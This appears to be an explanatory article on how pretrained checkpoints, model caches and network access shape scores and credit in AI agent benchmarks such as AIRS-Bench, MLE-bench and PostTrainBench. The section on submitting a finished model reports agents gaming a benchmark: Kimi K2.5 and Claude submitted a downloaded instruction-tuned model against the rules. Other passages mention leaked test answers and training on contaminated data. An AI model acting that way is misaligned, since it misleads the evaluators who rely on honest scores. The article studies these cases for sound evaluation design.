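# Pretrained checkpoints and network access as unequal conditions in AI agent evaluations

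## What checkpoints, model hubs and caches do in an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation in machine learning is a test in which an AI system builds a machine-learning model without human help. The evaluator supplies a dataset, a description of the problem and a metric, such as the share of correct answers. The AI system writes code, trains a model, checks its performance and revises it, often for a whole day. It then submits predictions for examples whose answers the evaluator has held back, and a grading script scores them. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed their test, *MLE-bench*, as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which track, among other things, how much AI systems can do on their own.

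*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with a scaffold, the procedure that prompts the model, runs its code and determines what to try next. A simple scaffold allows one attempt, while a more elaborate one keeps a tree of candidate programs and goes on improving the best of them. The harness is the software that runs the scaffold and sets the agent's machine, time limits and network. *AIRS-Bench* calls Meta's AIRA-dojo software a harness, while *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) calls it a scaffold. "Harness" fits better because AIRA-dojo also controls the machine and time limits. Because the same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next, evaluators repeat each task several times, and each repeated run is called a seed.

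An agent's resource conditions are everything it gets besides the task: hardware, time, network access, available trained models, and any information about them in the instructions. Evaluators are usually more interested in ideation, the agent's own choice and invention of methods, but a score reflects both.

### Why most solutions start from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a file of trained model weights, the numbers a model has learned, which a program can load and use or train further. It is usually the result of long training on a large, general body of data. Anyone who downloads the checkpoint can skip that training and only has to adjust the model to their own task, which is called fine-tuning.

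SICK, a dataset used in AIRS-Bench, shows why pretrained checkpoints are useful. Given a pair of sentences, the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training set is far too small to teach a model English from scratch, so the most successful agent that Lupidi and colleagues tried on this task started with two checkpoints that already handled English well, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. It fine-tuned both on SICK and trained a small classifier to combine their outputs, reaching 93.1% accuracy. The best published result (the "state of the art") was 90.5%, and it also came from fine-tuning a RoBERTa checkpoint.

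Training from scratch is still a sensible choice for some problems. Eight of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks concern molecules, proteins or time series. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that beat the published records on five of those eight with models it had trained from scratch. The other twelve tasks concern text, mathematics or code, and a day on one GPU (the processor that does the training) is too little to train a competitive language model. On those tasks, the available checkpoints largely determine how well an agent can do.

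### What happens when code loads a model

Checkpoints mostly come from a model hub, usually Hugging Face, which is a public site where anyone can download checkpoints and datasets. Evaluators often also store a set of checkpoints, called a cache, on the evaluation machines so that agents can load them without downloading them. Lupidi and colleagues gave their agents a cache of 193 checkpoints, which they say all date from 2021 or earlier, and also let the agents download others. When an agent's code requests a model by name, roughly the following happens.

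1. The code passes a name, such as "microsoft/deberta-v3-large", to a loading library. One line of Python is enough.
2. The library looks in the cache for files under that name. What people call one checkpoint is normally several files: a small configuration file that describes the model's architecture, files for splitting text into units, and the weights, which are by far the largest.
3. If offline mode is on, the matter ends there. Offline mode is a software setting that makes the library use only the cache. Either the files are present and the model loads, or the library raises an error. The setting does not block the network, and an agent's code can switch it off.
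4. If offline mode is off, the library contacts the hub. By default it does so even for a model in the cache, to check whether the stored copy is current. The first request is tiny and asks only for information about a file.
5. The hub then sends whatever files are missing, the library saves them in the cache, and the model loads. Or the hub refuses.

When a service refuses a request during a large evaluation, the common reason is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time. The service rejects requests over the cap with error 429. Hugging Face counts requests over five-minute windows, according to its *Hub Rate limits*. In a typical case, described in the forum thread *Getting 429 Too Many Request*, a user tried to load the model Qwen3-32B, but the hub refused the request for the configuration file, so the load failed before any weights were downloaded. A later version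 of *Hub Rate limits* recommends Hugging Face's own download library, which waits and retries after a 429 error.

A run can continue after an error. In AIRA-dojo, the language model receives the failed code, the error output and a debugging prompt. The prompt includes a note that offline mode is on by default, with instructions for turning it off if the agent firmly believes that a missing model caused the error. So the agent has to work out what went wrong. It may then go online, settle for a checkpoint it expects to find in the cache, or drop the idea. Going online takes some of the agent's time, and the other options may reduce accuracy. Readers cannot tell from the final score which option the agent chose or how it affected the result.

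### AIRS-Bench

Researchers at Meta, the University of Oxford and University College London released AIRS-Bench in February 2026. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers. Each task has a problem, a dataset and a metric, with a published record as the mark to beat. The agents get no starter code and no information about the record or the method behind it. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents built from six language models and three scaffolds. They ran at least 10 seeds per task, each for 24 hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU.

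Since metrics differ from task to task, the benchmark converts every result to a common scale. On it, 0 is the worst score that any run obtained on the task and 1 is the published record:

normalized score = [φ(agent) − φ(worst)] / [φ(record) − φ(worst)]

where φ(s) = −log10 |s − optimum|

The optimum is the best possible score, for instance 1.0 for accuracy. The logarithm gives weight to progress near the optimum. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999, because both cut the remaining error tenfold.

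SVAMP, for example, is a set of short arithmetic word problems. The record is 0.942, the optimum is 1, and the worst score is estimated at 0 in the task's files. An agent that answers 80% of the problems correctly has φ = −log10(0.2) = 0.699. The record has φ = −log10(0.058) = 1.237 and the worst score has φ = 0, so the agent's normalized score is 0.699 / 1.237, or about 0.57, although 80% may sound close to the record of 94%.

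A result better than the record scores above 1. A run without a valid submission counts as 0 in the average, which affects many runs, since only 55% or 60% of submissions were valid (the paper gives both figures). The zero point is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on who took part, and a single terrible run can set it.

The best agent, the open model gpt-oss-120b with a tree-search scaffold, averaged 0.40. On four of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the published record. The language models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the frontier.

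Newer results are much higher. In August 2026 Foster and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model of modest size, for the same 24 hours on one H200 with ten seeds. It averaged 0.684. They then added a step in which the language model compares 15 candidate programs and picks one before using GPU time on it, and the average rose to 0.711. With small trial experiments to inform the choice, it reached 0.729. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had beaten 11 of the 20 records in March, using eight H200s for about 72 hours, though their code audit found possible integrity problems in five of the 11. Qwen3.6-27B is not among the strongest current models, so these results don't establish an upper limit on what those models could do.

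### MLE-bench

MLE-bench is older, and its main score, the medal rate, is easier to interpret. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictive model for a given dataset. The grader compares the agent's submission with the competition's old leaderboard and applies Kaggle's rules for medals. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% if 1,000 or more teams took part, but only in the top 40% if fewer than 100 did. The medal rate is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal of any colour.

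In the original experiments, each agent had 24 hours and one A10, a far smaller GPU than the H200, and was usually run with three seeds. The best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle competitions, and had a medal rate of 16.9%. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o had a rate of 8.7%.

In April 2026, the top entry on OpenAI's leaderboard for the benchmark had a score of 77.78%, but its developers report that their agent used leaked test answers, and the leaderboard marks such entries. The best unmarked entries scored 61.33%, still more than three times the 2024 result. OpenAI lists faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, including four whose files give away the answers, and plans a corrected second version of the benchmark.

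Many papers report results on only part of the benchmark, either the 22 easiest competitions ("Lite") or a selection of 30. The top entry's medal rate on Lite is 90.91%, so a medal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which competitions it covers.

### Four comparisons that unequal resources can spoil

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their agent with a rival, FM-Agent 2.0, on the selection of 30 competitions, measuring each by its average percentile on the old leaderboards. After 24 hours their agent scored 71.8 and FM-Agent 2.0 scored 69.6. Both used Gemini 3.0 Pro, but their agent had eight GPUs and the rival had one. When they cut their own agent to a single GPU, its score fell to 56.8. Their agent also set aside a fifth of its training data to check its progress, which will have lowered its score somewhat. Which agent is better depends on whether the extra GPUs count as part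 of the agent.

The same scaffold can also score differently in two harnesses. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran their own implementation of AIDE inside AIRA-dojo and got a medal rate 10.68 percentage points higher than Chan and colleagues had reported. Their harness used an H200 instead of the A10 and allowed internet access for fetching software packages and checkpoints. Much of the gain may have come from the machine, the network or the surrounding software rather than from an improvement in AIDE, and we can't determine how much from the two medal rates alone.

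The age of the available checkpoints affects comparisons between an agent and a human or a published record. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The record listed in AIRS-Bench, 0.85, dates from 2020 and came from fine-tuning a model called T5-3B. An agent scored 0.88 with standard fine-tuning of DeBERTa-v3-large, a checkpoint released in 2021 that the record's holders could not have used. The agent's win therefore seems to show little invention. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a similar advantage on MLE-bench, where agents often have newer technology than the human competitors had. Agents can also be at a disadvantage. The SVAMP record belongs to a prompting method for GPT-4, a far stronger model than any in the AIRS-Bench cache.

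Changes in checkpoints also make it harder to read a rising benchmark score as progress in agents. The best AIRS-Bench average rose from 0.40 in February 2026 to 0.729 in August. Better language models surely account for part of that, but Foster and colleagues had also changed how the harness checks candidate programs during a run, and their record-beating solutions relied on newer checkpoints. On SVAMP, for instance, their agent wrote prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampled ten lines of reasoning per problem and took the majority answer, which gave 95.7% against the record of 94.2%. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, but the cache that Lupidi and colleagues list contains none of them. The February agents could in principle have downloaded one, if they had tried and the hub had allowed it. Measuring how much of the rise is due to the agents would require running the August agent with February's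 checkpoints.

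## Deciding how much of a result to credit to the agent

Four things can raise the score of a solution built on a checkpoint: what the checkpoint had already learned, which checkpoint the agent chose, how the agent adapted it to the task, and how the agent combined several models into one prediction. Only the last three are the agent's own work, and some of that work takes very little invention.

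In the AIRS-Bench task SICK similarity, a model has to rate how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The metric is Spearman correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the pairs with the ranking by human raters. One agent, which ran on gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa to predict the rating. It also compared the two sentences' vectors from Sentence-BERT, a checkpoint that turns a sentence into a vector and that the agent used without further training. It then averaged the three predictions, using weights learned by cross-validation. The correlation was 0.89, against a published record of 0.85. The checkpoints supplied the knowledge of English and the agent did the selection, fine-tuning and weighting, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

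### Three views of what counts

Many researchers would say that choosing and adapting public models is ordinary research, so the agent should get credit for the whole score. Human researchers set the records that agents beat on WinoGrande and the two SICK tasks by fine-tuning a public checkpoint, and nobody discounts those results for the checkpoint's pretraining. Finding a suitable model also takes work. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the literature for suitable architectures before it writes its first full solution. Full credit is also right if an evaluator wants to know what an AI system could accomplish on its own, because an agent outside the test would have the public checkpoints too.

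A newer checkpoint can raise the score by itself, as it probably did on WinoGrande, so crediting the agent with the full result is a poor way to compare agents that had different checkpoints.

A much stricter view is that only training from scratch shows ideation, and an evaluator can apply it by forbidding pretrained weights. Everything in the final model then comes from the agent's code and the task's data. But this rules out nearly every competitive solution on text tasks, and it doesn't guarantee originality. The agent that beat the record on Rideshare, a forecasting task, trained a bidirectional GRU, a standard kind of recurrent network. The language model inside an agent was itself pretrained on text describing thousands of such designs. An agent denied checkpoints can therefore still borrow ideas, which seem more important to exclude from a test of ideation than borrowed weights.

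The remaining view is that only the gain over a plain use of the same checkpoints counts. This removes what the evaluator supplied, and it has a precedent. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, took seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, gave agents the organisers' starter code with a working baseline, and scored them by

relative improvement = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline)

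An agent that submits the baseline unchanged scores 0, and one that matches the best human entry scores 100. The best agent averaged 9.3. Scores can be negative, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got −94.7 on a task about making a model forget part of its training data.

The weakness of this view is that someone has to define "plain use", and the definition can matter more than the agent. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, which predicts text but has not been trained to follow instructions, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold) reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untouched base models averaged 7.5% when given only the questions and 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so the agent's gain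 was 15.7 points over the first baseline and 5.1 over the second.

Against the base models with worked examples, the agent was ahead on only three of the seven benchmarks. Most of its advantage came from one of them, a test of function calling, where it scored 75.9% and the base models scored 1.7%. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format rather than because they lack the knowledge. A better prompt can fix some of those failures, so the 18.1% seems the fairer baseline for a claim about what the agent's training added.

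### Turning the gain into a number

An evaluator can report the full score and the gain side by side, since they answer different questions. To compute the gain, the evaluator writes a recipe before seeing any agent's results. The recipe is a short fixed script: load a checkpoint, add the standard output layer for the task, fine-tune with a preset learning rate for a preset number of passes through the data, and stop. If R is the set of checkpoints the agent could load, then

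credit = score(agent, R) − best score(recipe, c) over all checkpoints c in R

For an error metric, where lower is better, the sign flips.

In this formula the recipe also chooses the checkpoint, by trying all of them. That choice matters a lot. Suppose the evaluator names a modest default checkpoint in advance, and the recipe scores 0.80 with it. The agent picks a stronger one, with which the recipe would score 0.88. The strongest in the cache would give 0.90, and the agent's finished solution scores 0.89. (These numbers are invented.)

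| Who chooses the recipe's checkpoint | Recipe | Credit | What the credit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, in advance | 0.80 | +0.09 | Choice, adaptation and combination |
| The agent; the recipe reuses its choice | 0.88 | +0.01 | Adaptation and combination |
| The recipe, by trying every checkpoint | 0.90 | −0.01 | Adaptation and combination, minus the cost of a less than ideal choice |

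The same solution earns a large credit, almost none, or negative credit, depending on the row. The gap of 0.08 between the top two rows is the value of the agent's choice of model. In the bottom row, an agent can lose credit for a bad choice but can't gain any for a good one, which is harsh if choosing models is part of the job. Reporting the top two rows separates the agent's choice of model from its method and needs only two sets of recipe runs. The bottom row could need 193 sets, one for each checkpoint in the AIRS-Bench cache. If the agent combines several checkpoints, the recipe should use the best of them.

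A few details can distort the result:

- **Selection.** The recipe should pick its checkpoint on held-out training data, never on the test set. SVAMP has 300 test problems, so an accuracy near 80% carries a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the best of many checkpoints would look good partly by luck.
- **Seeds.** Beating a record on AIRS-Bench takes only one good run. Comparing an agent's best seed with the recipe's average would create credit out of noise, so both sides need averages.
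- **Failures.** A person has debugged the recipe, while even the best AIRS-Bench agent made a valid submission in only 80% of runs. It's clearer to compute credit on valid runs and give the failure rate next to it.
- **Search time.** The agent has 24 hours and the recipe may need one. Some of the credit is then for trying many settings, which takes no ideas. A tougher recipe would spend the same 24 hours on random learning rates and average its best few models.

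The difference between the agent's score and the recipe's is a safer measure of credit than that difference divided by the gap between the recipe and the published record. MLRC-Bench does this kind of division with its baseline. The division fails when a plain recipe with a newer checkpoint already beats the record, because the denominator is then negative. WinoGrande looks like such a case.

### The four records that AIRS-Bench agents beat

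Lupidi and colleagues describe the winning solution for each of the four tasks but report no runs that separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. The table lists the runs that would separate them.

| Task | Record | Agent | What changed | Run that would separate model from method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.88 | T5-3B replaced by DeBERTa-v3-large | The recipe on DeBERTa-v3-large |
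| SICK classification (accuracy) | 90.5% | 93.1% | DeBERTa-v3-large added; stacked ensemble | The recipe on each checkpoint alone; the same stack without DeBERTa |
| SICK similarity (correlation) | 0.85 | 0.89 | Three models averaged | The agent's RoBERTa-large alone |
| Rideshare (error, lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | Pretrained forecaster replaced by a small network trained on the task | The record's model, fine-tuned on Rideshare |

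On WinoGrande, the agent's plain fine-tuning is almost the same as the recipe, so it should get almost no credit for adaptation. The record holders used a slightly more elaborate method, scoring each answer by the probability that T5-3B gave to the words "entailment" and "contradiction". The agent may still deserve credit for picking DeBERTa-v3-large. Running the recipe on RoBERTa-large, which was also in the cache, would show roughly how much that choice helped.

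Credit is harder to assign for SICK classification, where the agent cut the error rate from 9.5% to 6.9%, or by about 27%, because several changes could account for the improvement. The agent split the training data into five parts and trained five copies of each of its two checkpoints, leaving out a different part each time. It then trained a logistic regression on the copies' predictions for the left-out parts to combine the two checkpoints. At test time it averaged the copies, so ten fine-tuned models contributed to each answer, while the previous record used a single model. Lupidi and colleagues call the solution original. That seems generous, since stacking is a familiar competition technique, and the scaffold's prompt describes the language model as a Kaggle grandmaster and recommends five-fold cross-validation where it suits the task. The agent still gets the credit because the scaffold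 is part of it, but the language model deserves less of that credit.

SICK similarity is the best case for crediting the agent's method, because the agent and the record holders both fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The record holders used a new loss function, while the agent averaged its RoBERTa-large with two other models. If the agent's RoBERTa-large alone scores about 0.85, the rest of the agent's score came from adding the other two models and averaging. An evaluator should also check which sentence pairs the record holders' model was trained on, since a model tuned on other data would be easier to beat.

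On Rideshare, unusually, pretraining favored the existing record rather than the agent. The task is to forecast 2,304 hourly series about Uber and Lyft rides in New York, 48 hours ahead. The record belongs to a general forecasting model that was pretrained on other time series and never fine-tuned on this dataset. The agent had no pretrained forecaster in its cache, but it did train on the Rideshare data. Its error was only 2.7% lower than the record, and fine-tuning the record's model might well close that gap. Since the agent used no checkpoint, the recipe here would have to be a simple network trained from scratch, such as a GRU with default settings.

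Some of the missing numbers may already exist. AIRA-dojo scores every candidate program on the test set, not just the one the agent submits. It prompts the agent to write a simple first solution without ensembling, and then to make one small change at a time. The saved runs on the two SICK tasks therefore probably include single-model versions of the winning solutions, with test scores, and publishing them would take no GPU time. Figures from other papers could also replace a recipe run if the training data, test split and metric match.

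### Checkpoints that other people already trained for the task

In SQuAD, another AIRS-Bench task, the model reads a paragraph and copies out the exact words that answer a question about it. The agents' cache contained seven checkpoints whose names show that they had already been fine-tuned on SQuAD or its successor, SQuAD 2.0. An agent could load one, run it on the test questions and submit the answers without training anything. This wouldn't be cheating, since the evaluators had supplied the checkpoints and told the agents about the cache.

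The credit measure can account for a finished SQuAD model in the cache if the recipe can also use a checkpoint unchanged. That model then sets the baseline, and the agent earns credit only for improving on it. Without that option, the recipe would replace the model's output layer and retrain it, which might well make it worse, and the agent would then get credit for leaving a good model alone. Having a finished model in the cache didn't guarantee success, though. The average normalized score on SQuAD was 0.28 across all agents, counting failed runs as zero.

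Other checkpoints nearly match a task. The cache had five models tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, as in SICK classification, and three tuned on sentence-similarity ratings other than SICK's. The winning solution for SICK similarity used Sentence-BERT, which may also be a near match. Lupidi and colleagues don't specify which version the agent used. If that version had already learned from human similarity ratings, less of the result would be due to the agent.

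If a checkpoint was trained on the test answers, the evaluator has to remove it. Subtracting a baseline can't fix the problem, because neither score then measures performance on new examples. The checkpoint's name may not reveal the contamination. Rank and colleagues caught Claude Opus 4.6 training on a public dataset of coding instructions that contained problems derived from HumanEval, the benchmark it was supposed to improve on. A checkpoint trained on that dataset would be contaminated by the same problems, but its name might not mention HumanEval.

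### Submitting a finished model instead of training one

PostTrainBench forbids agents to fine-tune any model except the base model they receive, but an agent could score much higher by breaking this rule and downloading a model that is already instruction-tuned. The developers of all four base models publish instruction-tuned versions of them, which average 51.1% on the same benchmarks, more than twice the 23.2% that the best agent reaches with ten hours of work. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent.

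After several failed attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Kimi K2.5 submitted the public instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B instead and wrote in its script, "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". Claude had made a similar swap in an earlier trial with simpler prompts. In another run, Claude noticed that the instruction-tuned version was good at function calling, but reread the task and went back to the base model. Rank and colleagues have a language model judge each run's code, and they give any run it flags the score of the untouched base model.

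The credit for a submission built on a downloaded model depends on which models the rules allow. PostTrainBench gives the agent a single checkpoint, and submitting another breaks the rules. Giving such a run the base model's score amounts to zero credit, which is reasonable. AIRS-Bench has no such rule, and agents may download instruction-tuned models. Foster and colleagues' agent beat the SVAMP record by prompting one. The baseline for that result would be the same model with a plain prompt and a single answer, and the agent would get credit for whatever its own prompt and its vote over ten answers added.

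However, zero credit can hide what happened. GLM 4.7 averaged 7.5% on PostTrainBench, the same as the untouched base models. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the agent's runs failed, changed nothing useful or broke the rules. Evaluators should report the number of flagged runs separately, and mention that the judge can both miss violations and flag legitimate runs, as Rank and colleagues do.

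An agent can also borrow from a finished model within the rules by training on text the model wrote. PostTrainBench lets agents use almost any data except the test questions, and Rank and colleagues expect that matching the official models will probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. To see whether the agent deserves credit for more than finding a good dataset, an evaluator could run a plain training recipe on the same data and compare the results.

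### What experiments on ideas have found

The credit measure uses scores to estimate ideation. A more direct approach is to change the ideas an agent works with, keep its resources the same, and see whether the score changes.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on MLRC-Bench with ideas from different sources. The agent closed 5.4% of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry using its own ideas, 3.5% using ideas from research papers and top competitors' reports, and 7.1% using ideas from another AI system, built on OpenAI's o1. They conclude that supplied ideas do not consistently help, and that agents struggle both to find good ideas and to implement them.

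The averages depend heavily on one task, rainfall prediction, where the agent scored 47.5 alone and 12.3 with human ideas. Without that task, the averages over the other six are −1.6 alone, 2.1 with human ideas and 1.7 with AI ideas, so the order of the first two reverses. Each figure is also the best of eight attempts. The data can support little more than "not consistently". If poor implementation was the obstacle, a good idea may have received a low score, and the credit measure will underrate it. Current agents write code far better than GPT-4o, so implementation may now be less of an obstacle.

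Ideas helped more in a later experiment on MLE-bench. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet ask a second model for advice whenever it got stuck. On 51 competitions, the average score rose from 50.6 to 58.5, on a scale from the worst human entry (0) to the best (100). The adviser was another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model. The two experiments may disagree because this advice, unlike the ideas in MLRC-Bench, took account of the agent's code and results so far, or because Kaggle competitions require less new research.

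Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested an agent on 22 easier competitions with and without an adviser. The agent scored 69.7 without one and 68.7 with one that always replied that it had no suggestions. It scored 75.0 with an adviser that only ever told it to keep improving its solution, and 80.1 with real advice. They call the effect of the vague advice small, but it is about half of the total gain (5.3 points out of 10.4). A good part of what looks like better ideas may therefore just be persistence, so an evaluator who credits an agent with ideas should check how long it kept working.

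Having several different ideas also seems to help. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench. They recorded which model architecture the agent planned to use in up to five initial ideas per run, then computed the Shannon entropy of that distribution. Entropy is 0 bits if the agent always plans the same architecture and 2 bits if it spreads its plans evenly over four. Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals.

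Stronger language models might have both more ideas and better code, so Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran an experiment. They changed the prompts in two scaffolds, both running DeepSeek R1, to request similar ideas instead of different ones. On MLE-bench Lite, the medal rate fell by 6.9 points with one scaffold and 8.4 with the other. This is decent evidence that narrowing an agent's range of ideas hurts its performance. But the changed prompts also dropped an instruction to make later ideas more complex, which could explain part of the fall. The experiment also doesn't show that making an agent's ideas more diverse than usual would help.

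The definition of an idea matters more for deciding credit. By this measure, an agent that plans to fine-tune an EfficientNet and then a vision transformer has two ideas, even if its code is otherwise identical, so this kind of diversity is largely the choice of checkpoint. An agent that tries more architectures has more chances to find a strong pretrained one, but a cache with few or no checkpoints would limit how much that diversity could help. The result therefore supports giving agents some credit for choosing models, but provides little evidence about whether they invent methods.

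Scores may also favour less original ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares research proposals before anyone implements them. Of the systems it measures, the idea-generating stages of end-to-end "AI scientist" agents produce the most feasible proposals, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, produces the least original. Fine-tuning a strong public checkpoint is a very feasible idea, and it beat the record on WinoGrande. An evaluator who cares about originality will have to judge the proposals as well as the scores.

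Some agents now produce part of the evidence themselves. The Pro² Agent of Chen and colleagues tests one change at a time, including a change of pretrained model, and rejects edits that include other changes unless those are necessary, such as a new learning rate to suit a new model. It keeps a change only if the gain reaches a target set beforehand. It won medals on 70.7% of MLE-bench attempts in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. An evaluator should be able to see from its records how much the score rose when it switched models and how much when it changed the method. The gain measured for each change depends on the order of the tests, because a trick that helps a weak model may add nothing to a strong one. An evaluator could check for this by rerunning the final solution with the original model.

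## Choosing which checkpoints to provide, and how old they may be

Evaluators decide before a run which checkpoints an agent can load, and that choice partly determines the agent's score. There are four basic arrangements, and the right one depends on what the score is meant to measure.

| Arrangement | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No pretrained weights | Testing whether an agent can design and train a model | Unlike most practical work on text and images |
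| Fixed list | Giving every agent the same checkpoints | The evaluator's taste in models can cap the score |
| Hub cut off at a past date | Comparing an agent with people who worked at that date | Hard to build, because hub dates are unreliable |
| Live hub | Finding out what an agent could do in practice | The hub changes between runs and holds models that may have seen the test |

### Training from scratch

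*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) forbids pretrained weights on six of its seven tasks, which include language modelling, image classification, molecular graphs and time series. The agent gets a working baseline script and 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 GPU, and may not download anything or install packages. The aim is to test what an agent knows about architectures, loss functions and optimizers, rather than how well it uses existing checkpoints.

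The exception is semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a photograph. With 1,464 training images and 80 minutes, an agent cannot realistically train a competitive model from scratch. Kampa and colleagues therefore supply two small DINOv3 backbones, pretrained networks that turn an image into features. The agent may use both, one or neither, and designs the rest of the model itself.

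The baseline script for this task already uses one of the two backbones, and an agent's score is its relative improvement over the baseline. The baseline therefore includes most of what the backbone contributes, and the agent gets little credit for it. A higher baseline also leaves less room for relative improvement. The segmentation baseline scores 0.660 out of 1, so the largest possible improvement is 52%. The image classification baseline, trained from scratch, scores 0.343, which leaves room for 192%. The task with pretrained weights can therefore count for much less in the average of the seven improvements.

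The main attraction of banning checkpoints is that scores don't depend on what a model hub held in the month of the test. An agent tested in 2028 could face the same conditions as one tested in 2026, apart from what its language model has learned in the meantime. The ban also removes some ways to win a result that means little. The agent of Hambardzumyan and colleagues used models trained from scratch to beat all but one of the AIRS-Bench records it beat cleanly. Four of those models predicted properties of molecules, with errors 8% to 29% below the record. The agent achieved this by combining several networks and adding features from physics, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe as competition-style optimization rather than new architecture.

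A ban on pretrained checkpoints is most damaging for text and image tasks, where choosing a checkpoint is a large part of the job, and makes the most sense for tables, molecules and time series, where people still often train from scratch.

### A fixed list and the AIRS-Bench cache

The AIRS-Bench cache is the best-documented example of a fixed list, although agents could also download other models. Most of its 193 entries are small text encoders, which output a label or a vector rather than text. They include BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA in several sizes, and versions that others fine-tuned for sentiment, emotion or toxicity. Lupidi and colleagues describe the newest as DeBERTa-v3-large from 2021, though a few entries look newer.

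The models that can write text (GPT-2, T5, a small Flan-T5 and a few code models) are weak by current standards. The largest entry of any kind, DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge, has about 1.5 billion parameters. None of the entries is a pretrained forecaster or a molecular model.

Some models on the list don't fit AIRS-Bench. The list includes image and speech models, although the benchmark has no image or speech tasks. It also includes a Russian spelling model and a BERT trained on patents, both of which would suit particular Kaggle competitions. The cache probably grew out of earlier work on MLE-bench. Reusing a cache saves work, but an evaluator should then check the list against each task.

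More than 15 models appear under two names, for instance "roberta-base" and "FacebookAI/roberta-base". This duplication is useful because an agent's code may request either name, and a cache that stores only one can miss the request. The agents therefore had fewer than 193 different models.

A list also lets the evaluator exclude checkpoints that others have already tuned for a similar task. On both SICK tasks, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that their agent used DeBERTa models already tuned on several sentence-pair datasets much like SICK. For classification, the agent could even keep the existing output layer. The researchers flagged both results as mostly model selection. To test adaptation, an evaluator should list only general-purpose checkpoints, in two or three sizes for each kind of data.

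Deciding how old the checkpoints may be is harder. Of the 20 published records in AIRS-Bench, 17 date from 2022 or later, which makes them newer than nearly everything in the cache. This gap matters a lot when the record came from a far larger model, but it doesn't always matter. For example, the record on SICK classification came from fine-tuning a RoBERTa model, and RoBERTa dates from 2019.

### What old checkpoints cost on SVAMP, FinQA and APPS

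The three tasks with the lowest averages across the 14 AIRS-Bench agents are SVAMP (0.01 on the normalized scale), FinQA and APPS (both 0.00).

On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the average corresponds to solving roughly 3% of the problems. GPT-4's record of 94.2% relied on a prompting template that makes the model work out what a problem requires before solving it. No model in the cache could use such a template well. An agent limited to the cache would have to teach arithmetic reasoning to a model like GPT-2 or T5, a much harder problem than the record holders faced. The age of the cache therefore explains much of the gap.

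FinQA is less clear. Its questions concern company reports and need both the text and a table of figures. The record is 0.78, but Lupidi and colleagues don't name the method behind it, or the one behind the APPS record. An archived leaderboard at Papers With Code 2's *Question Answering on FinQA* suggests that a small model can do well. ELASTIC, a system built on RoBERTa-large, has 68.96% there, and GPT-4 has 68.79%. RoBERTa-large was in the AIRS-Bench cache. On the benchmark's scale, 68.96% would be worth

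−log10(1 − 0.6896) / −log10(1 − 0.78) = 0.508 / 0.658 = 0.77

if the worst score is 0. So a cached checkpoint could in principle have supported a score of about 0.77, and the agents averaged 0.00.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents. ELASTIC is a full research project and learned from annotated calculation steps, which the AIRS-Bench training files may not include. The leaderboard may also measure accuracy differently from the benchmark. Even so, the age of the cache can't fully explain the gap on FinQA.

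APPS is similar. The agent's model writes five programs for each coding problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of the five passes every hidden test. In the results listed in Wizwand's *Program Synthesis on APPS*, a system based on CodeT5 with 770 million parameters solved 12.62% of problems this way, while Codex, with 12 billion, solved 7.46%. The cache contained CodeT5-large, which also has 770 million parameters. The CodeT5-based system used special training and 1,000 candidate programs per problem, so an agent would have needed a good method as well as the checkpoint.

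The agents had enough time and adequate hardware to download and run a larger model. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes, which downloads in two and a half minutes at 100 megabytes per second and fits easily in an H200's 141 gigabytes of memory. AIRA-dojo let a single program run for four hours. MLGym, the other harness, limited each action to one hour, which is still enough to answer 300 short problems.

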